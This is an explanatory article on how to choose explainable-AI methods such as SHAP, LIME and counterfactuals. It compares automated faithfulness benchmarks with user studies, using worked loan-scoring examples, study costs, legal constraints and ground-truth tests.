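# Using automated benchmarks to choose explanation methods for deployment or for user studies

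## Choosing a method to deploy and choosing methods to test on people

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research on showing people why a model gave the output it did. Many models in everyday use, such as those that score loan applications or read medical scans, do so many calculations that even their developers cannot trace an output back to a reason. An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why the model gave its output, such as a list of the factors that counted most or a similar past case. Researchers have published many such methods, so people who want to use one have to choose among them.

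A bank or a hospital needs one explanation method for its staff or customers. A researcher needs several to compare in a user study, an experiment in which people perform a task or give ratings while seeing explanations. User studies are slow, so both often start from computed scores, which are measures of an explanation that a computer can calculate without asking or observing anyone. The same scores can be good enough for choosing which methods to study but misleading for choosing the one to deploy.

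### One refused loan, three explanations

A hypothetical lender uses a model that doubles an applicant's income and subtracts three times their debts, both in thousands of pounds. The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 30, so the lender refuses the loan. Real credit models are far more complicated, but this one is simple enough to explain by hand.

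A feature attribution gives each input feature, here income and debts, a number for its contribution to the output. One of the best-known methods for producing such numbers is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP starts from the model's average output and shares out the gap between that average and the actual output. It reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one shifts the expected output, and averages those shifts over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, all of this shrinks to a single multiplication:

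contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

If the average applicant earns £42,000 and owes £6,000, the average score is 66. This applicant's income then contributes 2 × (30 − 42) = −24, and their debts contribute −3 × (10 − 6) = −12. Together they lower the score from 66 to 30. The applicant learns that low income lowered the score twice as much as high debts did.

A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model's output would have been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The same income would also secure a loan from the invented lender, because it brings the score to exactly 60, as does paying off all the debts.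 Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the outcome, but they add that several counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, partly because people can change some things about their lives and not others.

The lender could also show cases of earlier applicants with similar income and debts, and what it decided about them. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suggest this kind of explanation for a loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation. For the refused applicant, who mostly wants to know what to change, they suggest an explanation that points to features of the applicant's own profile.

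Three other methods recur in the studies that compare explanation methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) developed saliency maps for image classifiers. These show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class such as "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that does something similar for regions rather than single pixels. It measures how the class score responds to changes in the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still preserves where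 things are in the picture, and turns the result into a blurry heatmap of the regions that favoured the class.

Knowing what the user wants to ask narrows the choice of methods, though usually not to one. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe a financial institution whose data scientists wrote down four questions about their models. The toolkit offered both LIME and SHAP for the question "what features drove a decision for a certain input?", so choosing between them still takes some test.

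### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted the possible tests into three levels, a scheme the field still uses. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) restates it almost unchanged.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, loan officers would decide on applications using the explanations, and the researcher would count how many of the model's errors they caught. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it, which makes participants cheaper and easier to recruit. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses computed scores instead of people. The most common scores are meant to measure faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what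 drives the model's output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that computed scores are most appropriate once someone has validated the class of methods on people. They also allowed such scores where a method is still immature or where an experiment on people would be unethical. On this view, an earlier experiment on people makes a computed score meaningful, and a researcher who skips that experiment is assuming that the score reflects how well the method works for people.

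Most papers on explainable AI don't test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and when the researchers read those, they found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, included a human study. That figure is probably too low. The search looked in titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list, so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had tested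 its method with users. The two surveys covered very different sets of papers, so their results need not conflict.

### Forward simulation and the no-explanation control

Lay participants cannot grant loans, so a human-grounded study needs a simpler task that shows whether the explanations taught them anything about the model. The usual choice is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, judged an explanation contest in roughly this way in 2018. According to Arya and colleagues, data scientists saw the entrants' explanations without the model's predictions and had to work out the predictions. Accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and speed the other 30%.

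Counterfactual simulation is a closely related task in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this task to explanations of language models.

Accuracy on either task means little by itself, because people can often guess what a model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 students on two models, each with two possible outputs. Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% for census records. A useless method would therefore have scored about 70% on the census records. The important measure is usefulness, the improvement an explanation brings compared with having no explanation. Measuring it requires a no-explanation control, an arm (or condition)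 of the study in which people do the same task without explanations.

Hase and Bansal used each student as their own control. The student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs had no explanations in this test, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and would have given the answer away. The researchers also balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by guessing the true label. When they grouped results by type of data, the only clear gain among the five methods came from LIME on the census records, at 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9.

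In this design the control always comes first, so practice could account for part of any gain. *CoAX* (2026) describes a variant in which participants predict each case without an explanation and then again with one. Some sessions contain no explanations, so researchers can measure the effect of practice alone.

A control group that gets no explanation has a different problem when the outcome is a rating. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none, whatever its quality. In its experiment, a chess assistant recommended moves to learners, giving some an informative reason ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), some an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous"), and some no reason. The paper proposes the empty, or "placebic", explanation as a fairer baseline for satisfaction.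 *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, similarly found that explanations raised people's own sense of understanding, while results on objective tests of understanding were mixed. A study that relies on ratings probably needs both a no-explanation group and a placebic group, so it must recruit participants for one more condition.

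### What a user study costs

Participants' fees are small. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid 200 people £3.00 each to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations of varying correctness. The total was £600 before any recruitment platform charge, or about £150 for each of the four arms. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 167 people paid £2.75 each, roughly £460 in total.

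The labour of running a study costs much more than those fees. Baer and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, got approval from their university's ethics board, and calculated how many participants they needed. They generated artificial data, tuned it so that the deciding feature would be hard to spot without help, and wrote a comprehension check to screen out people who had not understood the task. Afterwards, two of them read and classified all 200 written answers, disagreed on 27, and settled those by discussion.

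Some of the work of a user study becomes apparent only when people try the task. Stefanowski describes a master's thesis survey that compared three methods for explaining image classifiers. A pilot round led the project to settle on ten familiar animals. The methods' different heatmap styles also confused pilot respondents, so the student had to redraw every explanation in one format. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues had to redesign the bonus scheme after the pilot showed that it gave people no reason to be careful once they had made a mistake.

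Recruiting experts is a separate difficulty, because a crowd platform can supply 200 graduates but not 200 cardiologists. Suh and colleagues noticed that several of the human studies they read had only two or three domain experts. Yet some questions need experts, such as the one in *The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study in which experts judge whether an explanation would let someone contest an automated decision under European data-protection law and are invited to give written reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that even studies with ordinary participants may be impractical for a machine-learning researcher because of the time and ethics approvals they require.

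### Two decisions and the price of a mistake

A benchmark ranking can be good enough for choosing which methods to test on people but not for choosing one to deploy. Suppose a team scores ten methods by computer, and the one that would help people most comes third. A hospital that deploys the top-ranked method has picked the wrong one, and it may not find out if, like many applied teams, it never runs a user study. A researcher who uses the same scores to drop weak candidates before an expensive user study might keep the top four. These include the best method, so the study has a chance to find it.

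For a researcher, wrongly dropping a good method during screening is worse than wrongly keeping a poor one. The study will still find a winner among the remaining methods, but with no data on the dropped method, it can't show that the dropped one was better. Only a new study could correct that error. Wrongly keeping a poor method adds one arm to the study, and the results will show that the method is poor.

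Adding that arm costs money, but the bigger problem is the loss of statistical power. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per arm gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. If the same 200 people were split over eight arms instead of four, each arm would have 25. By the same formula, the smallest difference the study could detect as reliably would rise to about 12 points, while the number of possible pairs to compare would go from 6 to 28. A researcher with a fixed budget who keeps every candidate to be safe may therefore be unable to tell the good methods from the bad. A study with crowd workers usually has room for a few doubtful candidates, but one with cardiologists may have room for only two methods and a control, so screening has to be nearly as exact as it would be for deployment.

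The hospital has less room for error, but it does not strictly need the best method. If the top two candidates would help its doctors about equally, choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. The serious mistake is to deploy a method that is much less useful than an available alternative, or one that leaves doctors worse off than no explanation would. One of ten methods will rank first even if none of them helps anybody, so the hospital cannot tell from the ranking whether to show explanations at all.

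## Defining the use case, the constraints and the candidate methods

Before a team scores any explanation methods, it has to write down who will see the explanations, what those people must do with them, and which result would count as success. It can then drop the methods that cannot work in that setting and list the rest as candidates.

### Users, tasks and outcomes

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort users into four groups. Developers want to find and fix faults in the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, use its outputs to make decisions. Validators, such as auditors, check it for fairness and legal compliance. Subjects are the patients or customers the model affects, and they may know little about the technology or the domain. One person can belong to several groups, as when a developer also audits the model.

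The groups also ask different questions about the same output, as the loan officer and the refused applicant do. According to *GFGE* (2026), a developer may be checking data quality, while a domain expert wonders whether the prediction fits established knowledge in the field.

The team also needs a measurable outcome, which it should choose before seeing any results. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline online payments, and recorded their accuracy and speed. Among the three explanation methods, accuracy was highest with SHAP (59.7%), though the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Decisions were fastest with TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees, at 43 seconds each. A company that hadn't decided beforehand how much accuracy it would give up for faster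 decisions could have justified choosing either method.

### Five purposes and their measures

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define five purposes that an explanation can serve, each with its own measure.

| Purpose | What should improve | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | The model, after an engineer uses the explanation to change it | Accuracy after retraining |
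| Knowledge extraction | The person's own knowledge or skill | A medical student's accuracy at diagnosis after being taught |
| Reliance calibration | The joint decisions of person and AI | Share of final decisions that are correct |
| Actionable recommendation | The situation of the person the decision affects | Benefit to people who follow the advice |
| System engagement | The person's use of the system | How often viewers watch the films it recommends |

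All five follow one pattern:

M(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)]

Here ξ is the explanation, X is whatever should improve, and X⁺ is its state after a person has interacted with the explanation. The function φ measures performance on the task, such as accuracy. E is the average over pairs of people and AI systems from the population the team cares about, so a result from students using a toy model doesn't give the value for cardiologists using a hospital's model. The formula has no term for properties of the explanation itself, such as faithfulness or brevity, so they matter only if they change how people perform.

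For reliance calibration, X is the team of person and AI:

M(ξ) = E[φ(team⁺)], where team⁺ = Adapt(team | ξ)

"Adapt" means that the person changes when they follow the AI and when they overrule it. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications and a loan officer accepts every recommendation, so 80 decisions are correct. An explanation that only makes the officer trust the model more leaves that total unchanged. If an explanation instead leads the officer to overrule 10 of the model's 20 errors, but also 4 of its correct recommendations, the total rises to 86.

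Actionable recommendation has two factors, because good advice achieves nothing if people ignore it:

M(ξ) = E[Follows × Benefit]

"Follows" is 1 if the person acts on the advice and 0 otherwise. The refused applicant in the earlier example could get the loan by earning £15,000 more or by paying off £10,000 of debts. Suppose the loan is worth £1,000 to each applicant in that position. If 5% of them act on the advice about income and 20% on the advice about debts, the first explanation is worth £50 per applicant and the second £200.

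The order of calculation matters because the formula multiplies the two factors for each person before averaging. Perhaps the 20% who clear their debts mostly have savings and could have borrowed elsewhere, so the loan is worth only £300 to them. The explanation is then worth £60 per applicant, even if the average applicant would have gained £1,000 from the loan. A survey limited to whether people would follow the advice doesn't measure how much the loan is worth to those who would.

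Kenny and colleagues say there may be more purposes than these five, which do not include forward simulation (predicting a model's output) or an auditor's check on legal compliance. Being able to predict a model's output may help a person decide when to rely on it, but a team that uses forward simulation as its outcome measure is assuming that it does.

### Constraints that rule methods out

Some methods can't run on the team's model, or can't run in time, however well they score elsewhere. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of more than 16 explanation methods, says that one method beats another outright only if it does at least as well on every test, runs at least as fast, supports all the same models and offers all the same kinds of output. The paper then drops the last two conditions by assuming that users compare only methods that fit their model and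 give the kind of explanation they need. A team has to do that filtering itself before it looks at the scores.

**Model type and access.** Jesus and colleagues worked with a live fraud-detection system and weren't allowed to change its model. They couldn't replace it with one simple enough to read directly, so they considered only post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. Because the model consisted of decision trees, they could use TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models.

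Saliency maps and Grad-CAM need gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input or an inner layer changes. A team that can only send inputs to a supplier's model and see its outputs usually can't get them. Gradients don't help with decision trees either, because a tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only inputs and outputs, though Dhar and colleagues point out that these methods often query the model hundreds of times.

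A method that only summarizes the whole model is unsuitable if a loan officer needs to know why one applicant scored badly. But a poor display is rarely a reason to drop a method, since a team can show the same SHAP values as a table, a bar chart or a sentence.

**Response time.** Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) compare five kinds of explanation in *Explainability Solution Space* for a bank that has 200 milliseconds to process each card payment, including the time to run the model. They rate each kind from 1 to 5 on properties such as fidelity and comprehensibility, then combine the ratings. The ratings come from the literature, not new measurements. Rule extraction, which approximates the whole model with a set of if-then rules, scores highest at 3.90, just ahead of SHAP at 3.82. But rule extraction runs only offline, so they recommend SHAP for live payments and rule extraction for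 weekly compliance reports. They estimate that counterfactuals take about 100 milliseconds, and suggest them only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews.

A slow method may have a faster version. The exact formula behind SHAP involves every possible subset of the features, and this bank's 87 features have about 10²⁶ subsets. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict SHAP values in one step, which takes milliseconds. This model picked the same top feature as a much slower calculation 90% of the time for one version of SHAP, but only 53% of the time for another. A team that plans to use a faster version should therefore score that version rather than the original method.

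In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A short list taken from a feature attribution can meet these requirements. A counterfactual alone may not, because it can omit a principal reason. For example, advising the refused applicant to clear their debts would omit their low income, which counted against them more than their debts did when compared with the average applicant.

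European law points towards a different kind of explanation. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to understand how the credit assessment had used their data. The court said it could be appropriate to tell such customers how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It also said that handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies in full from 20 November 2026 (Huertas, 2024), gives borrowers the right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically (text on Lawplayer).

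Other duties apply whichever method a lender picks. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 2027, banks in the state must show customers all the data AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes.

### How settings create separate candidates

A method's name doesn't fully specify what it will produce. As SHAP reveals features to the model, it needs stand-in values, called the baseline, for those still hidden. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of SHAP that differ only in where these values come from, and they also tested the versions with fraud analysts. Two versions use fixed values, either zeros or averages. The others draw values from sources such as the full range of each feature, the records of real people, or cases for which the model gave a particular output.

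American lenders already face a similar choice, because the CFPB's commentary accepts at least two ways to select the reasons for a refusal. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. The invented lender's score is twice the income minus three times the debts, both in thousands of pounds. Suppose that applicants who just pass earn £36,000 and owe £4,000 on average. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, which gives a score of 30.

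| Baseline | Score at baseline | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 66 | −24 | −12 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 60 | −12 | −18 |
| Zero income and zero debts | 0 | +60 | −30 |

The main reason for refusal is income in the first row and debts in the second. In the third, income counts in the applicant's favour. All three are correct SHAP explanations of the same output, but they answer different questions. The second is probably the most useful to an applicant who wants to know why others got a loan.

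A legal duty can rule out one setting of a method without ruling out the whole method. Conditional SHAP fills in the features not yet revealed with values from people who resemble the applicant on those already revealed. If postcode is correlated with income, conditional SHAP can give postcode a contribution even when the model never uses it. An American lender can't then list postcode as a reason, because the model didn't score it.

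Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter worked well enough at their default settings, while LIME needed adjusting, partly because it relies on random samples. They fixed the random seed and had LIME create 5,000 altered copies of each input. Belaid and colleagues tested every method at its default settings because many people use them that way, so their score for LIME might not apply to a tuned version. A team should therefore list each combination of method and settings, or configuration, that it might use.

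### The loan-review team's list

Suppose an American bank uses a model made of decision trees to score loan applications. The bank decides clear cases automatically from the score and sends borderline ones to a loan-review team. The team wants explanations that help its officers judge when to overrule the model, so the purpose is reliance calibration. The team will measure success as the share of correct final decisions on past loans, where the bank knows who repaid.

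The explanation must concern a single application, and it must update within two seconds because officers often correct an applicant's details while on the phone. When an officer refuses a borderline application, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons from both the model's score and the officer's assessment. Officers tend to copy the model's reasons from the screen, so the bank's lawyers reject any feature attribution that could name a factor the model didn't score.

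The team lists 20 configurations, and the constraints remove eight.

| Kind of explanation | Listed | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 6 | 2 conditional versions, which could name unscored factors | 4 |
| LIME | 3 | 1 with so many samples that it takes too long | 2 |
| Gradient-based attributions | 3 | All 3, because decision trees have no useful gradients | 0 |
| Counterfactuals | 4 | 1 with a slow search | 3 |
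| Similar past cases | 3 | None | 3 |
| Rules for the whole model | 1 | 1, because it doesn't explain single applications | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The four remaining versions of SHAP use different baselines: a sample of all applicants, a sample of those who just passed, a single average applicant, and zero. The sample of all applicants and the average applicant would give identical results for the lender's simple formula, but they can differ for a model made of trees. The team has shown that it could use all 12 candidates, but none has a quality score yet.

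### Different kinds of explanation and a control

The team could have filled its list of candidates with versions of SHAP, which are easy to produce. At most, it would then have learned from its user study which version of SHAP was best. Even that might have been hard to determine, because similar explanations may lead to similar decisions, and a small study can easily miss small differences between them.

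A varied list also helps the team avoid choosing the wrong kind of explanation. Kenny and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people made decisions without AI, with AI advice and highlighted features, or with AI advice and similar examples. Only the similar examples improved people's overall performance, and they did so on both tabular data and text. Researchers who had compared only feature attributions would have missed this. Kenny and colleagues also found that language models standing in for participants ranked explanations most reliably when the explanations were of clearly different kinds.

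The no-explanation control belongs on the list from the start, in addition to the 12 configurations. An automated benchmark can't score it because it has no explanation, so the team has to exempt it from screening and reserve an arm for it in the user study.

The team must also decide what people in the control arm will see. In the fraud study, analysts who saw the model's score without an explanation were right 51.0% of the time. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the method, although these gains were not statistically significant. Analysts who saw only the payment data, with neither a score nor an explanation, did best at 62.0%, but they were the slowest. Comparing explanations with the score alone isolates what the explanations add, so the loan-review team needs that control. If it can add another arm, showing officers only the application would reveal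 whether they decide better without the model.

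## Running automated tests on the candidates

The loan-review team has 12 candidates left and can now score them automatically. Every automated score depends on an assumption about what makes an explanation good, and a useless explanation can score well if that assumption is wrong. Most of the commonly used scores apply to feature attributions, which make up six of the 12 candidates.

### Deletion and insertion curves

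A deletion test removes features from an input one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. For an input with d features, the score is the average output along the way:

deletion = (1/d) × [f(x⁽¹⁾) + f(x⁽²⁾) + … + f(x⁽ᵈ⁾)]

Here f is the model and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input with its top k features removed. As in SHAP, removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline value such as zero. A lower score is better. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and puts them back in the same order, so a higher average is better.

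The arithmetic is easy to follow on a hypothetical loan model that multiplies four features by weights and adds up the results. This applicant scores 27:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Savings (thousands of pounds) | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Years at address | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years with bank | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Method A ranks the features by weight × value, as SHAP does for a linear model when the baseline is zero. Method B ranks them by weight alone, as a saliency map does, because the weight is the change in the score when a feature rises by one. The test replaces each feature with zero:

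| Method | Order of removal | Score after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Savings, bank, job, address | 15, 9, 4, 0 | 7.0 |
| B | Job, savings, address, bank | 22, 10, 6, 0 | 9.5 |

Method A beats method B on deletion, and also on insertion, by 20.0 to 17.5. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 13.0 for A and 8.0 for B.

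If the test lowers each feature by one unit instead of setting it to zero, Method A's scores become 24, 23, 18 and 16 (average 20.25), and Method B's become 22, 19, 17 and 16 (average 18.5). B now wins, although the model and both explanations have not changed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that this is a general problem even for linear models. The best order depends on weight × value with a zero baseline, but only on the weights when the test adds random noise to the features.

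*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks any such score into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. The loan example changed only which comparisons were made. Researchers also change how each comparison is assessed while keeping the score's name. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues track the model's uncertainty instead of its output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the probability that the predicted class changes, so a higher deletion score is better.

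Both curves depend only on the ranking, so an explanation that credited savings with 1,200 points would do as well as one that credited them with 12. Infidelity tests the sizes too:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

In this formula, I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attributions, and E is the average over many changes. The term I·φ is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the formula compares it with the actual change. If the applicant loses all £4,000 of savings, Method B's weight predicts a fall of 4 × 3 = 12 points, which matches the actual fall. Method A's 12 points already cover the whole £4,000, so the team must divide them by 4 before using the formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods and their scores, points out that infidelity depends on which changes the tester chooses.

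### Unnatural inputs and circular tests

Setting an applicant's age to zero can create an impossible record, such as a newborn with six years at the same bank. The training data contained no applicants like this, so the model's output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because age matters.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using 11 baselines such as black pixels, noise and local averages that resemble blurring. The deletion ranking changed with the baseline, while the insertion ranking changed much less. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the model had trained on. They conclude that insertion mostly favours methods that quickly make the picture look normal to the model again.

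A team can check for this problem by giving the model an input with every feature replaced. For most baselines in that study, the classifier still confidently predicted a class from such an image, so the image was not a neutral input. More realistic replacements can fail by restoring the feature the test was meant to remove. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, software that fills in a deleted background may add more snow.

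Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, deletes the top-ranked features throughout the training data, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions. Because the new model has trained on inputs with missing features, such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. But each fraction of features deleted requires training another model, and Belaid and colleagues object that retraining could alter the result.

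Some methods also do well because they work in the same way as the test. Value Zeroing, a method for language models, measures the effect of setting features to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* notes that it should therefore, in theory, be unbeatable on a deletion test that tracks the predicted probability. Similarly, a deletion test that replaces features with zeros would tend to favour the bank's zero-baseline version of SHAP over the other three. An explanation can even be optimised directly for the score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) did this with the insertion curve and describes how the score can stay high after the model has stopped relying on the internal features that supported its original output.

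### Tests with a known right answer

Functional tests avoid some of these problems by using a model so simple that the right explanation is clear in advance. In one test from Compare-xAI, the benchmark by Belaid and colleagues, the model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms affect the output in the same way, so they should get equal attributions.

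The Shapley value, which SHAP calculates or approximates, does give them equal attributions:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output once the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when feature i is revealed after those in S. With two features there are two orders, so each counts for half.

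If the symptoms are independent and each affects half of all patients, a quarter of patients have both, and the expected output is 20. It rises to 40 for patients known to have one symptom and to 80 for those known to have both. A second test adds 10 points for a cough, which makes the initial expected output 25. The expected output is then 50 for patients known to have a cough, 45 for those known to have a fever, and 90 for those known to have both.

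| Order | Cough, first test | Fever, first test | Cough, second test | Fever, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough revealed first | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Fever revealed first | 40 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

A method fails the first test if its two numbers differ by more than one unit, and the second if it doesn't rank cough above fever. The method behind TreeInterpreter, the fastest in the fraud study, can fail the second test. It follows a patient's path down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at that feature's step. In a tree that checks for a cough first, the expected output rises from 25 to 50 at the cough step and then to 90 at the fever step. Cough therefore gets 25 and fever gets 40, so the method ranks fever above cough.

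These tests check for a pattern, not exact values, so they can be used on methods with different definitions. The drawback is that an explanation of 90 for cough and 0 for fever would pass the second test. Belaid and colleagues also ran each test only once, without fixing the random seed, so a method that relies on random samples could pass by luck.

One candidate outputs random numbers, which makes it a useful check on the tests. It scored 13% on the fidelity tests, against 89% for LIME and 100% for exact Shapley values. But on a test of resistance to manipulation it scored 50%, while exact Shapley values scored 11% and LIME 0%. In that test, a model discriminates by race on real records but not on the artificial ones that many explanation methods create, and a method scores well if it ranks race highly. The random method ranked race near the middle on average, which was enough to beat methods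 that ranked it low because of the artificial records.

### Handcrafted networks and interventions

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to neural networks with weights set by hand, so that each network has one known behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. The table gives the average squared error of four methods on three of these networks. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on a straight path from a baseline to the input, while KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both approximate Shapley values.

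| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME (plain linear version) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

A team that tested only the weighted sum would have found no difference between these methods. The two Shapley approximations estimate the same values, so the gap between them probably comes from how they sample.

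The tests also exposed a software fault. DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where most other methods had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum, a popular library, applied in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero. A team should therefore test the software it will run, since a published result may come from a different version.

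Handcrafted networks can behave differently from trained ones. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted network with cancelling features but only 0.060 on a network that had learned the same task. Lee and colleagues think the handcrafted design pushed more gradients to zero, which made the test unusually hard for that method.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, took the right answer from the behaviour of a trained model instead. They built on an earlier set of cartoon birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. The importance of a part is the fall in the model's output when it disappears:

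g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't create an unnatural input. The framework extends this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. It scales the explanation's feature values and those of the correct answer to total 1 each, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. A perfect match scores 1. The best methods reached only 0.38 on silhouettes and 0.52 on time series.

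On tables, plain gradients scored 0.98, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. This gap partly reflects how the benchmark defines the right answer for a table, which is the change in output when a feature falls by one small step. A gradient measures almost exactly that. In the four-feature loan example, the same rule would give Method B a perfect 1 and Method A about 0.70, even though A correctly divides up the whole score. The benchmark result is therefore not a good reason for a bank to choose plain gradients if it wants to know how much an applicant's savings contributed in total.

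### Overlap with planted features

Other benchmarks plant the answer in the data. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe a testing platform with images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, and brain scans with artificial lesions. The pixels of the block or lesion are the ground truth. Two of the scores are:

precision = (number of top k features in the ground truth) / k

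importance mass accuracy = (attribution on the ground truth) / (total attribution)

Precision is measured over the k features the explanation ranks highest, where k is the number of features in the ground truth. Suppose the first two of four features are the true ones, and an explanation gives the four features importance scores of 6, 1, 3 and 0. Its precision is 1/2, because it ranks the third feature above the second. Its importance mass accuracy is 7/10, because the true features receive 7 of the 10 points of importance.

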